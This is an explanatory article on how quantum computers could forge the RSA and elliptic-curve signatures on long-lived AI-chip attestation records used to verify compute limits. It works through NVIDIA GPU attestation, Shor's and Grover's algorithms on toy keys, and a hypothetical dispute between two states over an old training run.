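# Quantum threats to long-lived signatures on AI compute attestation records

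## What an AI compute attestation record is and how long it must hold

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. The computer signs a short statement about itself with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Makers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, now build remote attestation into their chips. Their customers mostly want it for privacy. Before sending patient data to a rented processor in someone else's data centre, for example, a hospital would want proof that the chip is genuine and correctly configured.

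Governments could use the same statements as evidence that other states were keeping to any agreed limit on how much computing goes into training an AI model. A signed statement from the chips is harder to fake than a declaration from the company that owns them. An attestation record is a stored statement of this kind from a chip or its host computer. It describes the device's identity, firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and configuration, along with any workload data that the designers have bound to the record.

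Most attestation signatures are classical, which means they rely on RSA or elliptic curves and are safe only while nobody can work out a private key from a public one. A large quantum computer could do that, and new mathematics might make it possible on an ordinary machine. The break is the first moment when anyone, publicly or in secret, can forge signatures of a given scheme. After the break, a valid signature alone no longer shows that the chip made the record, because a recent forgery would pass the same check as a genuine record from years earlier.

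### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint. A chip can therefore hash several megabytes of firmware and report only the hash, a few dozen bytes that security engineers call a measurement. A reader with a trusted copy of that firmware can hash it too and compare the results.

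A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which the owner hands out so that others can check the signatures. In a small RSA example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the message, its hash would be different and the check would fail. A forger without the private key could find the right signature here by trying all the possibilities, but real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which makes that hopeless.

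Attestation hardware often uses ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, instead. All users share a curve, a starting point G on it, and the number n of additions after which the multiples of G repeat. The private key is a random whole number d smaller than n. The public key is the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times under the curve's addition rule. To sign a hash h, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of the point kG (reduced modulo n), and computes s = k⁻¹(h + rd) modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). The checker knows h and Q but neither d nor k, and computes the point s⁻¹hG + s⁻¹rQ. Because Q = dG, this point equals kG, so its horizontal coordinate modulo n must equal r. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of recovering d from Q, which is infeasible for any ordinary computer with known methods, even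 though computing Q from d is quick.

A signature shows that the holder of some key signed something, but not who the holder is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. When a browser opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate containing the bank's name and public key, signed by a certificate authority, a company that vouches for such identities. Often a second authority vouches for the first. The resulting certificate chain ends in a root certificate, in which an authority vouches for itself. The browser trusts the root certificate only because the browser's makers included a copy in advance.

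### How an NVIDIA GPU attests to its own state

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, publishes an outline of its attestation scheme but not the internals. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest by instrumenting the company's open-source drivers on a server with H100 GPUs, extracting reports and certificates as they passed through, and checking them against NVIDIA's patents. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents attribute attestation to two different processors on the chip, and the team could not tell which account is right. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't matter to someone using the GPU.

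During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private identity key into fuses on each H100. According to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half before manufacture is complete. Outsiders have to take that destruction on trust. This is a small thing to ask between a company and its cloud provider, but harder to ask of a government that regards NVIDIA's home country as a rival. Such a government could one day claim that copies survived.

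When the GPU starts, it first runs code in read-only memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor that boots from this code and sets up the chain of trust before any other firmware may run. The chip runs each later piece of firmware only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The GPU repeats this deterministic derivation at every full reset. Different firmware gives a different key, so the key that signs reports is tied to both the code that was running and the individual chip.

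Next, a verifier, which is a program acting for whoever wants the evidence, sends the GPU a challenge. The challenge contains a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that the verifier generates. The GPU has to include this nonce in the report it signs. An operator can't pass off a report saved last week as today's because the old report contains a different nonce.

NVIDIA's attestation report uses the measurement response format of SPDM 1.1, an industry protocol that computer components use to identify themselves to one another. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component or setting, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the whole report with its private attestation key. A verifier can check the signature with the public attestation key, but it needs five certificates to confirm that the key belongs to an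 NVIDIA chip.

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The chip's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The identity key of one chip | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | The model authority | The driver |
| Model | The authority for that GPU model | NVIDIA's root | The driver |
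| Root | Itself | Itself | A local copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply an entirely false certificate chain, including the root. The verifier also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads signed files of reference values, which list the correct measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

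NVIDIA has specified the signature algorithm more fully for some parts than for others. Nertney describes the H100's identity key as an "ECC-384" pair, which gives the family (elliptic curves) and the size (384 bits) but no algorithm. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the trays that link GPUs in the company's GB200 systems, gives the fullest description. Every attesting component there signs with ECDSA on the curve P-384 and hashes with SHA-384, which produces a longer hash than SHA-256. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) extends the account of fused keys and signed firmware to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, but puts algorithms outside its scope. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for both generations. The GPU's own reports probably use ECDSA on P-384 as well, but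 this is an inference. The uncertainty matters little here, since a quantum computer that could recover a private key on P-384 would defeat any signature algorithm that relies on such keys.

### A procedure for live use

Everything above assumes that the check takes place within minutes of the report. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that verifies reports for customers. According to Nertney, the service stores each nonce for 24 hours so that it can reject repeats, and it signs its verdict with a certificate that is also valid for 24 hours. Intel has a service that checks the host processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's issues no result. These choices are sensible for a customer who is deciding whether to send data the same day.

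Someone who opens a stored report thirteen years later can't count on NVIDIA's servers still responding to queries about a discontinued chip. The archive therefore needs its own copies of the certificates, reference files and revocation responses from the day of the report. It also needs the nonce, with some evidence of when the verifier issued it. The nonce shows the party that chose it that the report is recent, because that party knows it had just generated the number. Someone reading the file in 2041 can't tell the date from the nonce alone, and none of the GPU claims on NVIDIA's published list gives the time at which the chip signed.

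In this scheme, a protected virtual machine on the main processor holds the code and data before passing them to the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A full record would therefore contain signed evidence from both the processor and the GPU, each of which has its own manufacturer and certificate chain. Anyone who relies on the record later has to worry about the weakest of these signatures.

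### What a report establishes

NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its verification software can return. These include the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled. They also include whether the nonce matched, the signatures were valid, and the measurements agreed with the reference values.

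Nothing on that list counts operations or identifies the program the customer ran, the model it trained, the data or the length of the job. A GPU that spent an hour training a frontier model and one that sat idle for the same hour can return the same attestation results. Performance counters, which tally a chip's activity, would be the obvious way to tell them apart, but NVIDIA switches them off in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a tenant is doing. Confidential mode was designed to protect the tenant's privacy, and it hides some of the information an arms-control inspector wants.

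Even a record's identity claims hold only against some attacks. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who control the host computer, reflash the GPU's firmware or pull the card out of its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud tenant, but a government that owns 20,000 of the chips could sacrifice a few hundred of them in a laboratory. If it extracted a fused key, it could sign false reports without a quantum computer. Post-quantum signatures would not fix this weakness, so a doubtful record is not necessarily the result of a quantum break of the signatures.

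### Proposals to log the workload

To help enforce a limit on training, the record would have to contain information about the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for an inspector to retrieve later. A hash of the weights is enough, and it keeps the model itself confidential. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales so that no one could secretly stockpile chips and train on them.

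An inspector might start by collecting snapshot hashes from a sample of chips and asking the developer to produce, for each one, a stored version of the model whose hash matches exactly. The inspector would then rerun a few stretches of the training, starting from one stored version and checking that the declared data leads to the next. GPUs add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding errors, so this second check has to allow for small differences. A snapshot that doesn't correspond to any transcript is evidence of an undeclared run.

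The transcript also gives the size of the run. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who has confirmed the model's size and the amount of text can calculate this total without a counter on the chip.

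NVIDIA's report format would have room for a log of weight snapshots. The GPU's measurement store lets firmware extend a value instead of overwriting it, by hashing the old value together with the new entry. If the firmware added each snapshot to one of the 64 slots this way, a single hash in the signed report would commit the chip to the whole history, because changing an early entry would change every value after it. NVIDIA would have to be willing to supply new firmware and new reference rules, and its published claims so far don't include such a log.

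An attestation log covers only the chips that take part. It can show what 20,000 monitored accelerators did, but not that another 10,000 in an undeclared building did nothing, which is why Shavit's plan relies so heavily on monitoring the chip supply chain.

### Why the records have to last

The hospital in the earlier example needs the chip's signature to hold for perhaps a minute, while it checks the GPU and sends the data. A forgery that becomes possible ten years later wouldn't harm the hospital. Evidence for an agreement, however, has to convince people who weren't present, at a later date that is unknown when the chip signs.

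An attestation record may be needed long after the training run it describes, for example when a former engineer comes forward or a government obtains internal documents. Models also outlast the computers that trained them, because developers copy the weights and train them further. If an agreement counts all the compute used to train a model, an audit of a 2035 system may depend on training done in 2028. Similarly, after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors worked through the operating records of a plant that had started up in the 1970s to try to establish how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced.

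Inspectors could at least check an enrichment plant's paper logs against the plant itself. But by the time anyone disputes an old training run, the accelerators have probably been scrapped, so no one can send them a new nonce and request a fresh attestation. Verifiers have to rely on the stored record and whatever other evidence survives.

### An invented case: State A and State B

In a hypothetical case, State A trains a model in 2028 on 20,000 accelerators for 90 days. The run takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an agreement with State B sets a ceiling of 10²⁶. Every chip signs a report each hour, which makes 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million reports. In 2041 State B alleges that the run exceeded the ceiling.

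Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so by State A's account each chip averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the accelerators perform like H100s, whose peak in 16-bit arithmetic is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 39% of peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. To reach the ceiling in the same 90 days, the chips would have had to average 6.4 × 10¹⁴, or 65% of peak. That would be remarkable but physically possible, since at peak they could have reached 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Reports of today's kind would establish that 20,000 genuine chips were running approved firmware, but State A would also need the workload log to refute State B.

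State B might also accept State A's speed but dispute the number of chips or days. At that speed, 20,000 chips would reach the ceiling in 150 days, and about 33,300 chips would reach it in 90 days. In either case, State B would be alleging that reports that should exist are missing from State A's file.

The reports are easy to store. If each of the 64 measurements is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash, the measurements in all 43.2 million reports take up about 133 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. The signatures are more vulnerable, and they depend on far fewer keys than there are reports. If State A's chips follow NVIDIA's pattern, there are 20,000 identity keys, with the attestation keys below them and the same few certificate authorities above them all. Anyone who could forge one provisioner authority's signature could issue certificates for chips that never existed.

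Suppose quantum computers break the signature scheme between 2028 and 2041. State B could then forge reports from another 13,300 accelerators, each with a valid chain to the maker's root. State A could replace an embarrassing workload log with a more modest one and sign it again. Even if the damaging reports were real, State A could call them forgeries (repudiation), and nobody could prove otherwise from the signatures alone.

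## How a quantum computer could forge a signed record

A public key contains enough information to work out its private key, but ordinary computers using published methods would take far too long to do it. A large quantum computer could do it in hours or even minutes. Anyone who recovers a chip's private key this way can sign false reports exactly as the chip would.

### How a public key hides a private key

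The small RSA example in the previous section had a public key of 33 and 3 and a private key of 7. The number 33 is the product of two primes, 3 and 11, which the owner chose and kept secret. To get the private key, the owner subtracted 1 from each prime and multiplied the results, which gives 20. The owner then looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone who can split 33 into its factors can calculate the private key the same way. Real RSA keys use primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can multiply two of them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

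To break an elliptic-curve key, an attacker has to solve the discrete logarithm problem rather than factor a number. This means recovering the private key d from the public point Q = dG. The owner can compute Q from d quickly by repeated doubling, but doubling doesn't help an attacker recover d from Q.

### Shor's algorithm on a small key

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems by finding a period, the interval at which a sequence repeats. His paper *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* uses 33 as an example. If we choose 5 at random and divide its successive powers by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1. They then repeat from 5, so the period is 10.

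The fifth power, halfway through the period, leaves a remainder of 23. Squaring 23 gives the same remainder as the tenth power, which is 1, so 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24, is a multiple of 33. Neither 22 nor 24 is a multiple of 33, so each shares exactly one prime factor with 33. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, and the largest that divides both 24 and 33 is 3. Euclid's algorithm finds these common divisors quickly even for very large numbers.

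The attacker now has 3 and 11, calculates 20 from them as the owner did, and gets the private key, 7. To forge a signature on a message whose hash is 5, the attacker raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. The checker raises 14 to the 3rd power, gets 2,744, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 5, which matches the hash, so the signature passes.

Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 2 also repeat after ten steps, but the fifth power is 32, so the two numbers to test are 31 and 33, and neither yields a prime factor of the key. When the key is a product of two primes, at least half of the starting numbers work, so the attacker picks another.

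Listing the powers to find the period is easy for 33 but hopeless for a 600-digit number, whose period may be hundreds of digits long. Finding the period is the only step that requires a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a weighted combination of both, called a superposition. A row of 11 qubits can hold a superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 2,047, the range Shor's algorithm uses to factor 33. Each number has a weight, called an amplitude, which can be negative or complex. Reading the qubits gives a single number, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

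The machine starts with equal amplitudes on all 2,048 exponents and computes the remainder of 5 to each exponent in one pass. Reading the result now would give one random exponent and its remainder, which is no better than a guess, so the machine first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which picks out regular spacing. Exponents with the same remainder are 10 apart, so after the transform the amplitudes reinforce one another near multiples of 2,048 ÷ 10, or 204.8, and almost cancel elsewhere.

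Suppose the machine then gives 614. Dividing by 2,048 gives 0.2998, and the nearest fraction with a denominator below 33 is 3/10, so the period is 10. A reading of 410 would give 1/5 instead. The attacker would see that the fifth power of 5 doesn't leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, try twice the denominator, and again get 10.

Computing the powers takes more computation than any other step. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (Preuß Mattsson, Smeets and Thormarker, 2021) describes the whole attack as about as efficient as making one RSA signature, except that it has to run on a quantum computer. The difficulty is building a machine with enough reliable qubits, which the next section covers.

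### The elliptic-curve version

Attestation hardware mostly uses elliptic curves, for which Shor's method searches over two numbers at once. A toy example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The multiples of the point G = (5, 1) repeat after 19 steps. In this example, a chip's public key is Q = (0, 6).

The quantum computer calculates aG + bQ for every pair (a, b) in superposition. The pairs (17, 0), (10, 1) and (3, 2) all give the point (6, 14). Each time b goes up by 1, a has to go down by 7 to give the same point, so Q = 7G and the private key is 7. The Fourier transform extracts this pattern without listing the pairs. In an idealised run, the machine might output 4 and 9. Multiplying 4 by the private key gives 9 modulo 19, so the key is again 7, since 4 × 7 = 28 = 19 + 9.

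Lengthening an elliptic-curve key adds only limited protection against a quantum computer. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) found that the number of error-corrected qubits needed to break a key grows roughly in proportion to its length. Breaking P-384, the curve NVIDIA uses, would therefore take only about 50% more of these qubits than breaking a 256-bit curve, although the calculation would also take longer. RSA keys of similar strength are much longer than elliptic-curve keys, so quantum computers may well break elliptic-curve signatures first.

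Once the attacker has the private key d, forging an ECDSA signature requires no further quantum computing. The attacker hashes a false report, picks a fresh nonce k and follows the rest of the normal signing procedure. Nobody can detect the forgery by examining the signature, because it is a correct signature made with the chip's own key.

### Decrypting later and forging later

The more familiar quantum threat is to encrypted messages, which an adversary can copy today and read when a quantum computer becomes available. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) call this "harvest now, decrypt later" in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Suppose State A sends its training transcript to an inspector in 2028 over a link protected by elliptic curves, and State B taps the cable and stores the traffic. State B will be able to read the transcript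 once a quantum computer can break the encryption, and State A can do nothing after 2028 to prevent this.

Signatures are in a better position. An inspector who checked State A's reports in 2028 got the right answer, and a break in 2035 doesn't change it. The signature fails only for someone who checks it after the break and has no other proof of its age, such as a timestamp. State A can keep adding such proof until the break. PostQuantum, a specialist website, calls the danger "trust now, forge later" in *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?*. The forger doesn't need to collect signatures in advance, because the public keys are enough and an archive has to keep those in its certificates anyway.

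Arguments about decryption don't always apply to forgery. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) gives the long life of firmware and the decryption of stored messages as reasons to hurry with quantum-resistant attestation. The first reason is much stronger, because an attestation report is usually not secret, so an attacker gains little by reading it later. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, argues that post-quantum signatures only add effort while quantum computers are far from breaking current ones. That is true for a website login, which a server checks immediately, but not for a report that someone may first check in 2041.

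A forger of old records also has plenty of time. Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks that must finish while a cryptocurrency payment is pending, often within minutes, from "at-rest" attacks on public keys that have been exposed for a long time. The public keys in archived chip certificates are exposed for years, so even a slow quantum computer would threaten them.

### Which key an attacker would choose

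An attacker could target five kinds of private key used in NVIDIA's certificate chain. The table assumes that State A's 20,000 chips follow this pattern and share one provisioner authority.

| Private key recovered | What the attacker can sign | Keys needed to forge reports for 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's attestation key | Reports from one chip with one set of firmware | 20,000 for each set of firmware |
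| A chip's identity key | New attestation keys for one chip, and therefore reports with any firmware | 20,000 |
| The provisioner authority's key | Identity certificates for real or invented chips | 1 |
| The model authority's key | Certificates for new provisioner authorities | 1 |
| NVIDIA's root key | An entire new chain below the root | 1 |

Early quantum computers will probably be scarce and slow, which makes the targets in the bottom rows of the table more attractive. *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) points out that a machine that breaks one key a month could still be catastrophic. At that speed, an attacker would need about 1,700 years to break 20,000 identity keys but only a month to break the root key. Cloudflare likewise expects the first attackers to choose root certificates and other long-lived keys. If a later machine needed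 20 minutes per key, close to what Babbush and colleagues estimate for a 256-bit curve, it could break all 20,000 in about nine months.

The root key also lets an attacker backdate certificates, because the signer fills in the dates. In 2041 an attacker with the root key could write a model certificate dated 2026, a provisioner certificate dated 2027, and certificates for 13,300 chips dated early 2028. All of them would pass a check against the copy of the root that verifiers installed years before.

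The root key is poorly suited to changing the history of real chips, however, because the attacker would have to issue a new certificate, with a new key in it, for each existing serial number. If the chip maker or a neutral archive had kept the original, the two certificates would contradict each other. An attacker who recovers the chip's own identity key can leave the original certificate in place. State B, which wants to invent chips, would therefore target an authority's key, while State A, which wants to rewrite its own log, has a reason to recover the chips' own keys, even though that is slower.

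An attacker could also target keys outside the chain. With the key that signs NVIDIA's reference files, they could make the measurements of doctored firmware look approved. Replacing all these keys is slow, and Valsorda wrote in April 2026 that he had heard of no progress in moving hardware attestation to post-quantum keys.

### What a forgery of State A's records would have to match

State B would need about 28.7 million hourly reports to cover its 13,300 invented chips over 90 days (13,300 × 24 × 90). An ordinary server making a thousand signatures a second would sign them in eight hours. Making the reports agree with everything else that survives from 2028 would be harder.

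Every report identifies a device, so State B would need serial numbers for chips that the maker could plausibly have shipped to State A by 2028. The maker's factory and sales records may show that those numbers never existed or that the chips went to someone else. In the second case, the real owner might have its own reports from the same chip for the same hours.

Reference measurements are a weaker obstacle because the maker publishes them. A forger can copy the correct hashes for the firmware of the time, so this check would mostly catch careless mistakes, such as a 2028 report that includes a driver from 2029. Nonces are harder to fake. If a neutral verifier chose a new random number for each hourly report and kept the list, invented reports would have no matching entries. But if State B issued the nonces in 2028, it could add entries for the invented reports. The forger would also have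 to break the host processor's separate certificate chain.

The order of the workload log limits State A more than it limits State B. If the firmware hashed each weight snapshot into a running value, State A would have to recompute every later value to change an entry from day 10, and re-sign about 80 days of reports for each affected chip. It could do this quickly once it had the keys. But if anyone else held even one later value from one of those chips, the altered log would not reproduce it.

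State A would also have to produce stored models that match the hashes in its new log, and an inspector could rerun parts of the training to test them. State A might pass this test by actually training a smaller model. State B has an easier job because it can put 48 random bytes in a forged report and call them the hash of a secret model. State A would then appear to be hiding the model, because it can't produce one that never existed.

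Copies held by others are therefore the most serious obstacle to forgery by either side. A forger can fabricate a consistent file but can't change the copy that a third country received in 2028. A mismatch between the two would also reveal that somebody can forge signatures. Cloudflare suggests that the owner of a fast quantum computer might use it only to decrypt messages, to avoid detection. A state with such a machine would have to decide whether winning an argument about an old training run was worth the risk of revealing that the machine exists.

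### Why hashes largely survive

The third country could store a hash of the complete file instead of the reports themselves, as long as nobody can later find a different file with the same hash. Shor's algorithm doesn't help find such a file, because hash functions such as SHA-256 have no known repeating pattern for it to detect. Moody and colleagues write that NIST doesn't expect to replace its hash standards as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography.

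The best general quantum attack on a hash is Grover's search, which looks for an input that gives a chosen output. Suppose one of four candidates is correct. The machine gives each an amplitude of 1/2, then flips the sign of the correct one, which lowers the average amplitude to 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about this average, so the three wrong candidates go from 1/2 to 0 and the correct one goes from −1/2 to 1. The flip and reflection together make one step, which is enough to find the answer among four candidates. With more candidates, each step makes less difference, and the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so a search through a million takes about 785 steps.

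For SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, Grover's search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and in each step the machine must compute the hash in superposition with constant error correction. *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks* (Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues, 2016) designs a circuit for this and estimates that it would need about 6,200 error-corrected qubits running for 2¹⁵⁴ cycles, in total some 275 billion times more work than the step count suggests. At ten million cycles a second, the search would last about 6 × 10³¹ years. Running it a thousand times faster would take a million machines, as Preuß Mattsson and colleagues explain. The 2016 estimate is ten years old, but *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) still relies on it. SHA-384, the hash in NVIDIA's published signature scheme, raises the number of steps to 2¹⁹².

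### The dispute over collisions

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. It is easier to find than an input that matches a given hash, because the attacker can choose both inputs, but it is useful only if the attacker finds it before lodging the hash. In 2028, State A could prepare two versions of a workload log with the same hash, lodge the hash, and later show whichever version suited it. An attacker who becomes able to find collisions only in 2041 can't use them against a hash that an honest party lodged in 2028.

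Finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations on an ordinary computer and about 2⁸⁵ with the fastest quantum method. That method fills a table with 2⁸⁵ hashes, then uses Grover's search to find another input whose hash is already in the table. A larger table shortens the search but takes longer to fill, and at 2⁸⁵ hashes the two steps take about equally long.

| Attack | Steps for SHA-256 | Steps for SHA-384 | Storage for SHA-256 |
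|---|---|---|---|
| Match a given hash, ordinary computer | 2²⁵⁶ | 2³⁸⁴ | Very little |
| Match a given hash, Grover's search | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² | Thousands of error-corrected qubits |
| Find a collision, ordinary computers | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² | Very little |
| Find a collision, fastest quantum method | 2⁸⁵ | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵ entries, readable in superposition |
| Find a collision, small quantum memory | 2¹⁰² | 2¹⁵⁴ | 2⁵¹ entries in ordinary memory |

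Cryptographers disagree about whether the fastest quantum method is an improvement. Its table would fill about 80 trillion 20-terabyte disks, and the quantum computer would have to consult all of it in superposition at every step. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues side with the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who compares methods by multiplying the amount of hardware by the running time. That product is about 2¹⁷¹ for the quantum method and 2¹²⁸ for ordinary machines. About 2⁴³ cheap hashing chips working in parallel could find a collision as quickly as the quantum computer, with far less hardware. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (2017) also accounts for energy and finds no quantum advantage, even with optimistic assumptions.

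Researchers responded to this criticism in 2017 with an algorithm that needs very few qubits and keeps its table in ordinary memory. *Does quantum lattice sieving require quantum RAM?* (2024) puts its requirements for SHA-256 at 2¹⁰² steps and 2⁵¹ stored entries. Someone who considers ordinary memory cheap will count this as a quantum advantage, but a sceptic can answer that 2⁵¹ ordinary processors would find a collision in 2⁷⁷ steps each.

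*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Collision Finding and Element Distinctness* (Magniez and Zur, 2026) proves that quantum algorithms that treat all hash outputs alike need more hash computations when they have less memory. The number of computations squared, times the memory, can't fall much below the number of possible outputs, which is 2²⁵⁶ for SHA-256. With room for a trillion entries, such an algorithm would still need about 2¹⁰⁸ computations. It is not known whether an algorithm that treats some outputs differently could beat this limit. The 2017 algorithm does treat some outputs differently, but it only matches the limit if its ordinary memory is counted.

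For attestation records, the dispute has little practical effect. At a million steps a second, even the 2¹⁰² steps of the 2017 algorithm would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ years. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend SHA-384 or longer for quantum-resistant measurements, while Preuß Mattsson and colleagues consider SHA-256 sufficient. Designers of new records might as well use SHA-384, since it adds only 16 bytes.

The greater danger to a hash is a flaw in its design, which an ordinary computer could exploit. Finding a collision in SHA-1, the predecessor of the SHA-2 family, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ computations, but researchers did it with 2⁶³. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) describes a collision attack on a version of SHA-256 reduced from 64 steps to 39. If someone extended the attack to all 64 steps, new records would need a different hash, but old records might still be secure. Valsorda notes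 that SHA-1 still resisted attempts to match a given hash after collisions appeared. A hash that an honest State A lodged abroad in 2028 could likewise remain secure.

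## When RSA and elliptic-curve signatures could fail

Nobody has publicly recovered a properly generated RSA-2048 or P-384 private key from its public key. Engineers can estimate how large a quantum computer would need to be to do this, and their estimates fell sharply during 2026. Mathematical discoveries that would let ordinary computers do it are much harder to forecast.

### Qubits, errors and gates

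A physical qubit is a single piece of quantum hardware, such as a trapped ion or a small superconducting circuit. Designers often assume that about one in a thousand operations on it has an error. An attack on an elliptic-curve key takes tens of millions of operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which can go much longer without an error.

Error correction relies on redundancy, as an example with ordinary bits shows. If each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only when at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the vote is wrong about once in 100 million. A quantum computer can't copy a qubit or read it without disturbing it, so it repeatedly checks whether groups of qubits agree and corrects those that don't. It also has to correct phase errors, which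 change the sign of an amplitude and have no counterpart in ordinary bits. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes a logical, or error-corrected, qubit as hundreds of physical ones.

A Toffoli gate is an operation on three qubits that flips the third if the first two are both 1. Designers can build the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm from Toffoli gates and operations that take fewer resources. Each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared quantum states that take many resources to make, so the number of these gates largely determines how long an attack takes. The number of logical qubits determines how big the machine has to be.

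The number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates also determine how reliable the machine has to be. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls their product the volume of a run. A circuit with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates has a volume of about 57 billion. A single logical error can spoil the result, so the chance of an error per logical qubit per Toffoli gate has to be well below one in 57 billion.

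### Google's estimate for 256-bit curves

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated the quantum computing resources needed to break a key on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They calculate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either one, whereas a 2023 design needed about nine million.

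The 500,000-qubit figure is for a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and makes one error per thousand operations. Google's existing chips are similar but far smaller. The team assumes that the control electronics take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and adds 50% to get 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. Half of the calculation depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the public key.

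Quantum computers built from trapped ions or neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those built from superconducting circuits. An attack that takes 20 minutes on a superconducting machine would take them roughly a day and a half to two weeks, which is still fast enough to forge a signature.

Google published a zero-knowledge proof in place of its circuits, which lets outsiders confirm that the team has a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. The proof covers the most resource-intensive step, adding two points on the curve, and tests the circuit on 9,000 random inputs. In April, Babbush and colleagues fixed a software bug that had made it possible to cheat the proof. The estimate no longer depends on that proof, because in June Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design, with code that anyone can run, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*.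 This design uses about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

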